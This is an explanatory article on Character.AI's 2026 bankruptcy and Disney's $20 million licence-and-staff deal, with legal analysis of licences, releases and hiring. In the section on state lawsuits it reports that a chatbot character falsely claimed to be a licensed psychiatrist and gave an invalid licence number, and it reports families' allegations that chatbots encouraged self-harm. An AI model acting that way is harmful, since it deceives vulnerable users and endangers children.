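# Disney's $20 million deal for Character.AI's technology and staff in the October 2026 bankruptcy

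## Character.AI, Disney and the events before the bankruptcy

Character.AI is a chatbot platform where people talk to AI characters, many of them made by other users. The company behind it, Character Technologies, Inc., filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with an opening bid of $20 million from The Walt Disney Company. Under the bid, Disney would get a licence to certain intellectual property and some of the company's rights to sue, which is less than the purchase of the company or its technology that early reports often described. The licence is non-exclusive, so others can hold the same rights, and perpetual, so it never expires, according to the CBS News article *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney hired most of the staff through separate arrangements.

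Families had also sued Character.AI over suicide, self-harm and sexual content involving children, and states had brought their own cases. Anyone who bought Character Technologies' shares would have owned a company that still faced those claims. Disney's bid for only the technology and staff can therefore be read as an ordinary purchase from a failing business or as a way to avoid the lawsuits. Both readings depend on what happened before the filing, especially why the company ran out of options.

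### The platform and its income

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, two former Google AI researchers, founded Character.AI in 2021. *Disney Offers $20 Million for Character.ai Intellectual Property Amid Bankruptcy* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that both returned to Google under a 2024 deal that also gave Google a licence to the company's technology. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) puts the company's 2023 valuation at $1 billion, after a $150 million funding round led by the venture capital firm a16z.

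The platform runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next. A user gives a character a name and a personality, and other people can then talk to it. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a lawsuit over a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist, cites the company's own blog for a figure of more than 20 million monthly users worldwide and a statistics website for a figure of more than 18 million characters.

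The company also told the bankruptcy court that it had 163 million users, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026). That is eight times the monthly figure, so it must count more than monthly active users, perhaps every account. The company raised the number to avoid mailing each user a notice of the case. If users are not creditors, it does not have to, and blog posts and links in the app are enough.

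Basic use was free, and a subscription at $9.99 a month bought priority access and shorter waits. The company added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. According to court motions described in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026), subscription payments came through the payment processor Stripe, app purchases came through Google's and Apple's stores, and advertisers paid by bank transfer. Insurers also paid into the account that received the advertising money, to reimburse the company for certain legal settlements.

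### The families' lawsuits

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in 2024, alleging that a chatbot on the platform had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. By December 2024, plaintiffs had also filed claims in a federal court in Texas, alleging that the chatbots had drawn minors into harmful conversations.

Three more families sued on September 15, 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York. They blamed Character.AI and Google for a suicide, a suicide attempt and children's exposure to sexual content. Law360, a legal news service, has pages on two of the cases, *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* and *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Across all the suits, according to Maxwell, parents accused Character.AI of exposing minors to sexual material and encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence.

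In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case, the Texas case and the three cases from the previous September. The parties did not publish the terms, though the insurers' reimbursements suggest that the company did not pay the full cost of its settlements.

The families' accounts remain allegations because these cases settled before a jury heard the evidence or a judge decided whether a chatbot had caused a death. The company did not win a ruling in its favour either. A settlement binds only those who sign it, so the January agreements did not affect the claims of other families or of the states.

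While the cases were pending, Character.AI added pop-ups that pointed users to mental health resources. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chatbot conversations for people under 18, leaving them only more limited features such as making stories and videos. California's public health department then warned parents that some teenagers might suffer serious distress at losing a chatbot they had grown attached to. The state also passed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human and their operators to have a protocol for minors who talk about suicide.

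### States and regulators

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they kept children safe on companion chatbots and how they made money from engagement. Character Technologies was one of the seven, according to Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026). Such orders require companies to provide information and are not accusations of lawbreaking. Senate Democrats also looked into the safety practices of Character.AI and similar platforms.

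State governments went further and sued Character.AI, Kentucky in January 2026 and Pennsylvania on May 1. Pennsylvania's case concerned a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, and did not involve children. A state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April. When the investigator wrote about feeling sad, empty and tired, the chatbot brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. Asked about a licence, it claimed to hold one in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number.

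Pennsylvania's Department of State argued that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, and asked the court to order the company to stop. The theory was awkward for Character.AI because Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act allows the state to get an injunction without showing that anyone was injured. Families in the injury suits would have had to prove that a chatbot harmed a particular child, which is hard. But the state must still establish that the company itself practises medicine when a character on its platform claims to be a doctor, and no court had settled that by the time of the bankruptcy.

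By October 12, 2026, the five family cases had ended in agreements, but Pennsylvania and Kentucky were still in litigation with the company. Colorado entered an appearance in the bankruptcy on October 13 without giving its reason. On October 14, a group of state attorneys general told the judge that any sale of the company's data had to deal first with privacy and the protection of minors, as Law360 reported in *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*.

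### Disney's letter of September 2025

Disney's first known dealings with Character.AI came in September 2025, when it sent the company a cease-and-desist letter over chatbots that users had made of Disney's characters without permission. Character.AI responded by removing Disney characters from its platform.

Besides alleging copyright infringement, Disney wrote that the chatbots were known, "in some cases, to be sexually exploitive and otherwise harmful and dangerous to children", and that this was damaging its reputation. Disney had put the alleged dangers in writing a year before it made its bid, so it knew what the families were alleging.

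Disney's relationship with Character.AI had improved within a year. In September 2026, Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its chief technology officer. A month later, *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (Knapp, 2026) reported Disney's bid.

### Costs, revenue and the search for a buyer

Colin Adams, who succeeded Anand as chief executive, described the company's finances in a sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court. The figures here come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's reporting of that declaration.

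The computing power to run a language model for millions of people cost Character.AI $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Its revenue was far lower, peaking at $5.3 million a month from all sources, including advertising. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in their best month and less than $1 million in some others.

Adams described the company's efforts to cut costs. It moved its computing to cheaper chips. It stopped building its own models from scratch and instead further trained open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also cut staff, and many other employees left because they doubted that the company would last. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing (about $7 million a month) and $19.7 million on pay and benefits (about $2.5 million a month). By August its losses had fallen, but they were still $8 million to $9 million a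 month.

Character.AI began looking for new investors or a buyer more than a year before it filed for bankruptcy, and in August 2025 it hired an investment bank. The bank approached about 28 parties and received one proposal, which the company judged it could not act on. Adam Dunayer of Houlihan Lokey, the investment bank that took over in September 2026, told the court that potential buyers had liked the product and its users but had found that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". An overhang here means possible future costs that nobody can yet estimate.

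This account calls for some caution because Dunayer's firm had not run the failed search, so the explanation is second-hand. Dunayer also gave it in support of a request for a quick auction, which a judge is more likely to allow if potential buyers have already had a chance to make an offer. Still, the explanation fits the rest of the record. Rijo points out that the company's advisers had not previously linked the lack of buyers to its legal exposure in any filing in the case.

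### What the filing did

Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company that files is the debtor. Everything it owns, including cash, software and its right to sue others, becomes the estate. The debtor must manage the estate for the benefit of its creditors, the people and organisations it owes money to.

A secured creditor has rights over particular property, as a mortgage lender has over a house, and can be paid from that property. An unsecured creditor has no such rights and shares with others what remains after paying secured debts, the costs of the case and certain debts to which the law gives priority. People who sue over an injury are normally unsecured creditors. They count as creditors even if the company denies owing them anything, because bankruptcy law treats a disputed right to payment as a claim.

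Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 to sell its business rather than to shed debt and carry on. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), a blog post on the day of the filing, the company told users that it hoped for an offer that would keep the platform running and that it would otherwise wind the platform down. Its later formal notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), describes a sale of "all or substantially all" of its assets. Disney is the stalking horse bidder, the first bidder, whose signed offer sets the minimum that rivals must beat.

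Bankruptcy petitions report assets and liabilities in broad ranges, and Character.AI put both between $50 million and $100 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* therefore gives its debt as more than $50 million. The company had about $59.4 million in the bank, enough to last roughly seven months at its August rate of loss, so creditors can argue over that cash as well as Disney's $20 million.

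The company listed more than 200 creditors. Pennsylvania and Kentucky, which had both sued the company, were among the 20 largest unsecured creditors, according to Rijo. Pennsylvania's listing is a little puzzling because its May complaint asked for an injunction, not money. The listing may reflect penalties the company feared or some other debt to the state.

### The causes that the company named

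Character.AI gave users and the court slightly different explanations. In its message to users, it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In its court papers, it first cited the high cost of developing AI entertainment, and said that this cost, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to generate enough cash. Adams wrote that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times".

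The figures support the account in the court papers. Even after two years of cuts, computing alone cost about $7 million a month in 2026, while the company's highest monthly revenue ever was $5.3 million. It would have lost money even with no lawsuits and no staff to pay. Koebler reports that the company admitted in its filings that legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

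The lawsuits also mattered. Many AI companies spend far more than they earn, but OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new money, as Koebler observes, and Google and Meta can cover the costs of AI from advertising. Character.AI had no parent company with an advertising business to cover its high costs, so it needed a rescue from outside. If Dunayer's account is right, it was the legal claims that deterred potential rescuers. By September 2026 the company was negotiating with two parties, one of which was Disney.

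### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Disney sends its cease-and-desist letter. The Federal Trade Commission orders seven chatbot companies to explain their child safety measures. |
| September 15, 2025 | Three families sue Character.AI and Google in Colorado and New York. |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for users under 18. |
| January 2026 | Character.AI agrees to settle five family lawsuits. Kentucky sues. |
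| May 1, 2026 | Pennsylvania sues over the chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist. |
| August 2026 | The first investment bank's work ends without a sale. |
| September 2026 | Karandeep Anand joins Disney. |
| September 18, 2026 | Disney and Character.AI sign a transition services agreement, under which Disney lends back former Character.AI employees to keep the platform running. |
| October 12, 2026 | Character Technologies files for Chapter 11 in Delaware. |
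| October 13, 2026 | Date of Disney's $20 million stalking horse agreement. |
| October 14, 2026 | State attorneys general raise privacy and the protection of minors with the court. |
| November 4, 2026 | The court approves the rules for bidding. |
| November 18, 2026 | Deadline for objections to the sale. |
| November 24, 2026 | Deadline for rival bids. |
| December 1, 2026 | Scheduled date of the auction. By December 6 Character.AI has named Disney the successful bidder for its part, and another buyer has won the platform. |
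| December 7–8, 2026 | Hearing on whether to approve both sales, which the court had first set for December 3 and 4. |

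## What the $20 million pays for

Knapp described Disney's bid more accurately than some early coverage did, as a "non-exclusive perpetual license" of certain intellectual property. On the same day, Dent (2026) made the bid sound broader by writing in *Character.AI just filed for bankruptcy, and former foe Disney may buy it* that Disney might buy the startup "for parts".

The contract is the Stalking Horse Transaction Agreement of October 13, 2026, between Character.AI and Disney Worldwide Services, Inc., a Disney affiliate. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* calls what Disney would receive the "Disney Target Assets". The company's later announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says the $20 million buys "certain Company assets", including the licence and "certain Company claims", meaning some of Character.AI's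 rights to sue.

That description leaves out the releases, in which Character.AI gives up its right to sue Disney. The company announced a single price for the licence, the claims and the releases together.

The $20 million does not seem to pay for the staff, because Disney may keep them even if the sale falls through. State attorneys general argued that Disney would keep the former chief executive and the other employees even if a rival outbid it, as Rijo reported in *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (2026).

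### What a non-exclusive, perpetual licence is

A company that writes software normally owns the copyright in the code. It may also own patents on its methods, and it may have trade secrets, which are valuable know-how it keeps confidential. The owner of any of these rights can sue to stop others from using what the right protects.

An assignment transfers that ownership to the buyer, and the seller then needs the buyer's permission to keep using the code. Under an exclusive licence, the owner keeps the title but promises that only the licensee may use the code, often within an agreed market. The owner normally has to stay out of that market too. Under a non-exclusive licence, the owner agrees not to sue the licensee for using the code, but can still use it, sell it or license it to others.

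The US Copyright Act makes the same distinction. Its definition of a "transfer of copyright ownership" includes assignments and exclusive licences but expressly excludes non-exclusive ones. Under that definition, Disney would acquire no copyright from Character.AI, however freely it could use the code.

Disney's licence is non-exclusive, which let Character.AI sell the same technology again at a higher price. At the auction, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform, including the app, website, brand and AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. It plans to keep Character.AI running, which requires using the company's code. If Disney had taken an assignment of that code, Smirks and Pangs would have needed Disney's permission to operate the service. An exclusive licence could have caused the same problem.

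Disney gives up a good deal of control in return. It cannot stop Smirks and Pangs from improving the code or licensing it to a rival entertainment company. It also normally cannot sue an outsider who copies the code, because that right belongs to the owner. Google has held a licence to Character.AI's technology since 2024, so Disney would be at least the second large company with rights to some of it.

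An owner may be able to terminate a "perpetual" licence if the licensee seriously breaks its terms. Lawyers use a separate word, "irrevocable", for a licence that the owner cannot cancel. The company has publicly described the licence as "perpetual" but not as "irrevocable", so the termination clause in the agreement matters.

The buyer may also be unable to pass the permission on, because US courts generally do not let the holder of a non-exclusive copyright or patent licence transfer it without the owner's consent. The bidder is Disney Worldwide Services, so its sister companies, such as the film studios and theme parks, can use the technology only if the agreement covers them. A buyer like Disney would almost certainly insist on that.

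### What the licence covers

Character.AI's announcement describes the technology in the deal only as "certain Company intellectual property", which could cover nearly everything the company wrote or very little of it. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) cites a Wired report that Disney wanted the company's trust and safety technology, along with patents, code and other creations. This is a second-hand account of what Disney wanted, so it is weaker evidence than the agreement itself.

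Trust and safety technology is the tools a platform uses to find and block harmful content, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from steering a conversation towards self-harm. Disney would need such tools for any talking character it offered to children. Although families accused Character.AI of failing to protect children, the company had run chatbots for millions of people and had to deal with what they typed, and few entertainment companies have comparable experience.

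"Code" could include the programs that Character.AI used to train its models. These programs adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model produces the desired text. The finished model is the resulting file of weights. A company with the training code but no weights can train its own model on its own data if it has the staff and the computers.

According to the company's announcement, the AI models go to Smirks and Pangs, which will therefore own the weights. Disney could still have a non-exclusive licence to use them. But the company mentioned the models when describing the platform sale and not when describing Disney's purchase, which is consistent with Disney mainly getting code and know-how.

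Disney may also have had little reason to want the models. Character.AI was by then adapting open-weight models instead of building its own. It could license only its own additions to those models, and Disney could download the rest for free.

The evidence on user data is clearer. The announcement says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts and data will not go to Smirks and Pangs. The privacy dispute has also been about the platform sale. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for whoever acquired the platform and its users' data, before any platform buyer had come forward, and that the company's template contract for the sale included none of them. Smirks and Pangs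 then signed a contract that depends on a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). Public descriptions of Disney's package don't mention chats or accounts.

| | Disney | Smirks and Pangs |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed technology | Permission to use it, with no end date | Ownership, with Disney's licence attached |
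| AI models | Not mentioned | Ownership |
| App, website and brand | Not mentioned | Ownership |
| User accounts and chats | Not mentioned | Transferred, except those of under-18s |
| Price | $20 million | More than $32 million in cash and other consideration |

### The company claims

Company claims are Character.AI's own rights to sue others, such as a supplier that broke a contract or an employee who left with confidential files. These rights are part of the estate, so the company can sell them with the court's approval. Disney is not buying claims against the company, such as a family's lawsuit over harm to a child.

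A definition in the transaction agreement determines which of these rights Disney would get. The announcement's phrase "certain Company claims" does not reproduce that definition, and on its own it could equally mean claims against Disney, its affiliates and the people it hired, or claims against outsiders.

Disney has an obvious reason to acquire the legal claims against itself and its new employees. The people it hired know how the technology works. Whoever controlled Character.AI's legal rights afterwards might accuse them of using its trade secrets at Disney, or accuse Disney of damaging the company by hiring them. A creditor might also want an investigation into whether Character.AI's former managers got enough for the company in their dealings with Disney. None of this shows wrongdoing, but even a weak claim costs money to defend against, so a buyer may pay to be rid of it.

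The second sale gives Disney another reason to buy the claims against it. Smirks and Pangs is buying the assets outside Disney's deal, and a right to sue is an asset. If Disney didn't buy these claims, they could go to the new owner of a chatbot platform that might compete with Disney for users. A claim against Disney disappears once Disney owns it, while a claim against one of its new employees survives on paper, though only Disney could bring it.

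Claims against outsiders might bring in damages, for example if another company had copied Character.AI's code. But in *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that someone who buys a right to sue over past copyright infringement, but owns no exclusive right in the work, cannot bring the case. Disney would have only a non-exclusive licence, so copyright claims against outsiders might be of little use to it. Contract claims do not face that particular problem.

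The more likely purpose is to protect Disney and its new staff, although the definition could cover both kinds of claim. The releases make this reading more plausible because they are also meant to protect them.

### The releases

Character.AI told creditors in the first version of its sale notice that the assets would be sold free and clear, but did not mention any releases, which are promises not to sue. After states objected, the company rewrote the notice to list ten provisions of the order that it would ask the judge to sign if Disney won. In one provision, Character.AI releases Disney and the former Character.AI staff Disney hired. The release covers claims from "the beginning of time" until the sale closes or the judge enters the order, whichever is later, according to *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* (Rijo, 2026).

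"The beginning of time" is standard wording in American releases and means that no past event is too old to be covered. The end date matters more because the release would cover nearly everything that happens while Disney's staff are on loan to the platform. If Disney did that work badly in November, Character.AI could lose its right to complain about it once the sale closed.

Character.AI had also granted releases before the bankruptcy, to Disney and to its former chief executive, Karandeep Anand. The states objected that the sale order would quietly confirm these releases, as Rijo reported in *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (2026). Confirmation would help both Disney and Anand, because a release is much harder to attack once a court has approved it. Otherwise, a company that gives away something of value shortly before bankruptcy, which can include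 a right to sue, may be able to take it back for the benefit of its creditors.

The families and the states do not give these releases. Character.AI can give up only its own rights, and a parent's claim over a child's death belongs to the parent. The states pointed to other parts of Disney's proposed order that work differently, including an injunction against claims by litigants and government authorities.

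A release by the company can still affect injured people, because some claims they might expect to bring belong to the estate. In *In re Emoral* (2014), people who said a chemical had injured them wanted to sue the company that had bought the manufacturer's assets, arguing that the buyer was a mere continuation of the seller. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that this argument rested on facts common to all the creditors, so the claim belonged to the estate. Because the bankruptcy trustee had already released the buyer, the injured people could not pursue the claim.

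The same reasoning might apply to a family that tried to sue Disney as the continuation of Character.AI. Character.AI's release could end that claim without the family's consent. It would not protect Disney from a claim that Disney itself had injured someone, for example with a chatbot it launched later.

The releases could reduce what creditors receive, because any money from the released claims would have gone to them. When judges in Delaware review a settlement of an estate's claims, they usually follow *In re Martin*, a 1996 decision of the same appeals court. They weigh the chance of winning, the difficulty of collecting the money, the cost and complexity of the case, and the interests of the creditors. Applying that test properly requires an estimate of what the claims against Disney are worth. Because the $20 million is a single price for everything, it is hard to tell how much Disney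 is paying to be released from those claims.

### Why the order joins the contracts together

If Disney wins, Character.AI will ask the judge to approve a "single, interrelated, and integrated transaction". According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, this covers the October 13 agreement and the September 18 transition services agreement, whose schedules and exhibits include an Exclusivity and Prepayment Agreement. The approval would also cover the releases and waivers in these contracts and actions the parties have already taken under them.

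A judge who approved the licence would also be approving agreements that Disney and Character.AI made more than three weeks before the bankruptcy. The two companies signed a non-disclosure agreement on August 19. On September 18 they signed the services and exclusivity agreements and a binding term sheet. The contracts signed that day gave Disney the right to recruit certain employees.

The notice does not explain the wording, but bankruptcy law suggests some reasons. The first is that a company in bankruptcy can usually keep old contracts that help it and reject those that don't, but it must keep or reject each contract as a whole. If the September and October contracts are parts of one transaction, Character.AI cannot easily take Disney's money under one and reject its own promises under another. The same would apply to a trustee who later took over the case.

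The wording also helps Disney answer a charge that it paid too little. Bankruptcy law lets an estate recover property that the company transferred in the two years before filing, if the company was insolvent and did not get reasonably equivalent value in return. The September releases might look like a gift on their own, but Disney can argue that they were part of a larger exchange and that the whole $20 million should count toward the value Character.AI received. Court approval would also give Disney some protection on appeal, because section 363(m) of the Bankruptcy Code generally preserves a completed sale to a good-faith buyer.

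The states asked the court not to approve the September contracts through an order about bidding rules, though they did not ask it to undo the contracts. They were concerned that creditors would see the case as a sale of technology and not notice that approval also settled the terms of Disney's dealings with the company before it filed for bankruptcy.

The link between the contracts affects the money too. By late October Disney had already paid $5.5 million, which Character.AI keeps whoever wins. The states calculated that any rival bid above about $15.2 million would leave the estate better off than Disney's. That figure makes sense only if the $5.5 million counts towards the $20 million:

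- Disney would have $14.5 million left to pay ($20 million less $5.5 million).
- If a rival won, the estate would lose that $14.5 million and would owe Disney a break-up fee of $700,000.
- The rival would therefore have to bring in more than $15.2 million for the estate to gain.

If the $5.5 million were paid on top of the price, the break-even point would be $20.7 million. The states evidently read it as an advance on the price, and the word "Prepayment" in the agreement's title supports that reading. According to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026), the bidding rules nevertheless required a rival to offer at least $21.7 million, and this minimum stayed in place despite the states' objections.

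For creditors, this means the sale should bring in about $14.5 million of new money from Disney. If the advance arrived before October 12, any unspent part is already in the $59.4 million that Character.AI had in the bank when it filed, so adding the full $20 million to that balance would count the advance twice.

### What happens when someone else owns the code

Character.AI is licensing its technology to Disney while selling the code itself to another buyer. It expects both deals to close on or about December 31, 2026, if the judge approves them. Disney would then hold a licence to technology owned by Smirks and Pangs, or by the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, if the first platform sale fails.

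Ordinary intellectual property law mostly protects Disney here. Under section 205(e) of the Copyright Act, a written non-exclusive licence signed by the copyright owner prevails over a later transfer of the copyright. Similarly, the buyer of a patent takes it subject to existing licences. The new owner therefore cannot cancel Disney's licence merely because it never agreed to one.

Bankruptcy complicates this because the company is selling the platform free and clear of other people's interests, and a licence might count as one. The contracts avoid the problem by keeping Disney's rights out of that sale. Smirks and Pangs agreed in November to buy every asset outside Disney's licence. It also knew about the licence when it bid, and presumably offered less than it would have for technology nobody else could use.

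A separate rule, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, protects licensees when the owner of the technology goes bankrupt. Congress added it in 1988 in response to *Lubrizol*, a 1985 federal appeals court case in which a bankrupt company had rejected a contract that let another firm use its metal-coating process. The court held that the other firm lost the right to use the process and could only claim damages. Technology companies saw that they could lose any licence if the licensor went bankrupt.

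When a bankrupt licensor rejects a licence of intellectual property, section 365(n) lets the licensee either treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep using the technology for the rest of the contract's term, including any extension to which it has a right. A licensee that keeps the technology must still pay any royalties the contract requires, and cannot reduce them to make up for the licensor's failures. The bankruptcy definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, US patents and copyrighted works such as software, but not trademarks. However, the Supreme Court held in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019) that rejecting a trademark licence does not end the licensee's rights either.

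Disney may never need section 365(n) in Character.AI's own bankruptcy. A bankrupt company can reject contracts that it made before filing and that both sides still have to perform. Character.AI filed on October 12 and the transaction agreement is dated October 13, so the licence comes from a contract made during the bankruptcy, subject to the court's approval. Once Disney has paid in full, both sides may also have little left to perform. The binding term sheet of September 18 is older than the filing, so section 365(n) could matter if the October agreement fell through and Disney tried to rely on the term sheet.

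Section 365(n) would be more useful to Disney if the next owner, Smirks and Pangs, also went bankrupt. The business it is taking over was still making heavy losses in August. Disney's licence would predate the new bankruptcy, and the new estate might try to reject it or sell the code free of it. Disney could then invoke section 365(n) and keep using the technology. In the *Crumbs Bake Shop* case (2014), a bankruptcy judge in New Jersey held that a free and clear sale did not wipe out such rights unless the licensees consented. Other courts do not have to follow that decision, so a careful licensee would still object to the sale in good time.

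Section 365(n) lets a licensee keep using the technology, but the licensee cannot force the bankrupt owner to fix faults or supply new versions. Unless the agreement gives Disney a right to updates, its version and the one behind Character.AI will diverge after the sale as each company changes its own copy. This is less of a problem for Disney than for most licensees because it has already hired many of the people who know how the code works.

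## How Disney took on the staff

Disney recruited Character.AI's staff in the weeks before the bankruptcy, starting with the chief executive, Karandeep Anand. On September 18, 2026, the animation news site Cartoon Brew reported that Anand would become Disney's first company-wide chief technology officer. Anand officially started on October 2, ten days before Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, according to a later article on the site (Lang, 2026, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*). Anand reports to Disney's chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, and oversees Disney's technology infrastructure, data and AI platforms, and engineering teams.

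Anand's appointment at Disney became public on September 18, the same day that Disney and Character.AI signed their main pre-bankruptcy contracts. *Character.AI绝大部分员工有望被迪士尼雇佣，前三年总计可获 1.8 亿美元薪酬* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report, describes the appointment as part of a wider technology licensing agreement. The dates do not show who negotiated for Character.AI. A chief executive about to join the other side would normally leave such talks to the board, and whether Anand did so matters in judging the releases that Character.AI gave to Anand and Disney.

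Colin Adams became chief executive of Character.AI no earlier than mid-September. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, wrote on October 13 that Adams had held the job for less than a month. Most of the cost-cutting that Adams described to the court happened before Adams took over.

Character.AI had about 86 employees at the end of September, and 66 of them went to Disney. *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* (Stenlund, 2026) counts Anand among the 66. *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney ahead of bankruptcy* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 18 stayed, which leaves two people unaccounted for, who may have left for other reasons. *Disney's Bid Includes Job Offers for at Least 60 Character.AI Workers* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives only a minimum, which is consistent with the other figures.

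According to 杨, Character.AI admitted that morale had been extremely low and that its team had been close to leaving en masse. The company had a reason to stress this, since it wanted a court to approve its deal with Disney, which had hired most of its staff. But the claim is believable, because many employees had already left over doubts that the company would last.

### What the hiring costs

Disney expects to pay the recruits about $60 million a year, or $180 million over three years. Character.AI's creditors have no right to this pay, which is separate from the $20 million that goes to the bankruptcy estate. The EconoTimes headline misleadingly presents the job offers as part of the bid.

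Rijo (2026), in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company*, reported both amounts the day after the filing. *After Hiring its CEO, Disney is Spending $60 million on Character.ai Employees* (2026) gave the yearly figure. Lang (2026), in *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI*, took the three-year figure of $180 million from Business Insider, which had found it in the bankruptcy filings. Bloomberg's figures also came from the filings, so the many reports of $180 million do not independently confirm it.

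It is less clear whether the $180 million includes retention bonuses. 杨 reports a further $30 million in these bonuses on top of ordinary pay. Lang describes the $180 million as money to "compensate and retain" the recruits, which suggests that it already includes them. Disney's total is therefore either $180 million or $210 million.

Disney will pay part of the retention money one and two years after its deal with Character.AI closes. If the deal closes on December 31, 2026, as planned, those payments will fall at the end of 2027 and 2028. So although the employees' jobs do not depend on the sale, some of their money seems to.

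The $60 million a year averages about $909,000 for each of the 66 people. Some will earn far less, because a chief technology officer's pay raises the average. The total is about $5 million a month, twice Character.AI's monthly spending on pay and benefits for its whole workforce in the first eight months of 2026. Shares may explain part of the gap, since startups often give them to employees in place of higher salaries. Shareholders in a bankrupt company get paid only after all its creditors, so the recruits' shares in Character.AI had probably lost most of their value.

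Disney will get three years of work for the $180 million, so the full sum should not be treated as a purchase price for the team. Only the amount above what Disney would have paid similar engineers hired elsewhere resembles a price. That amount would reach $20 million if the recruits cost an eighth more than comparable staff, or $180 million instead of $160 million. Disney may well be paying more for the people than for the licence, but the published totals are not enough to prove it.

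Disney was cutting jobs elsewhere at the time. It eliminated about 1,000 in April and hundreds more in July, including roughly 150 at the animation studio Pixar. Tech Times UK's *Disney Cuts Hundreds as AI Team Expands Under New CEO* (2026) reported several hundred more on September 30, including technology workers. Disney was evidently not short of technology staff in general but wanted this particular team.

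### Why a bankruptcy court cannot sell employees

A bankruptcy court can sell what belongs to the estate, but that does not include the company's employees. At most, the company has contracts with them. Character.AI is based in California, where employment without a fixed term is "at will", meaning either side can normally end it at any time.

A fixed-term contract would not have changed much. American courts do not order people to keep working, partly because the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. California's Civil Code also bars courts from ordering anyone to perform personal services. An employer whose engineer leaves early can at best sue for damages.

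Bankruptcy law lets a company transfer many contracts to a buyer without the other party's consent. For example, a buyer can take over an office lease even if the landlord would have preferred another tenant. But section 365(c)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for contracts where ordinary law lets the other party refuse to deal with a substitute, and personal service contracts are the standard example. The judge therefore could not transfer Character.AI's engineers to Disney or to Smirks and Pangs, the winning bidder for the platform, without the engineers' consent.

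A buyer that wants the staff must offer them jobs, which it can do without first winning an auction. Disney could therefore hire the team in September and October, while others could still bid against it for the licence.

Character.AI would have found it hard to win the staff back after October 12. Section 503(c) of the Bankruptcy Code limits what a company in Chapter 11 can pay its executives to stay. The company must show, among other things, that the executive is essential to the business and has a genuine job offer elsewhere at the same or higher pay. The rules for ordinary employees are looser, but creditors can object to their bonuses too. Neither restriction applied to Disney, which was spending its own money.

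### Why California law allowed direct recruitment

In many other states, Character.AI could have asked its engineers to sign non-compete agreements, promising not to work for a rival for a certain time after leaving. A recruiter would then have to wait, risk a lawsuit or pay the old employer. California has refused to enforce most such agreements since the nineteenth century. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or their share in one.

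The California Supreme Court applied the state's ban on non-competes strictly in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had agreed not to work for some of the firm's clients for 18 months after leaving. The firm argued that the restriction was narrow and left him plenty of other work, but the court still held it void. A state law in force since 2024 extends the ban to non-competes signed outside California.

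Engineers who change jobs may use their general skills, but they still cannot take their old employer's trade secrets, such as confidential code or training methods. Disney's licence lets the recruits keep using whatever technology it covers. Without it, Disney would have had to keep them from rebuilding parts of the system from memory. Disney also benefited from hiring the people who built the system, because few of its own staff understood the code.

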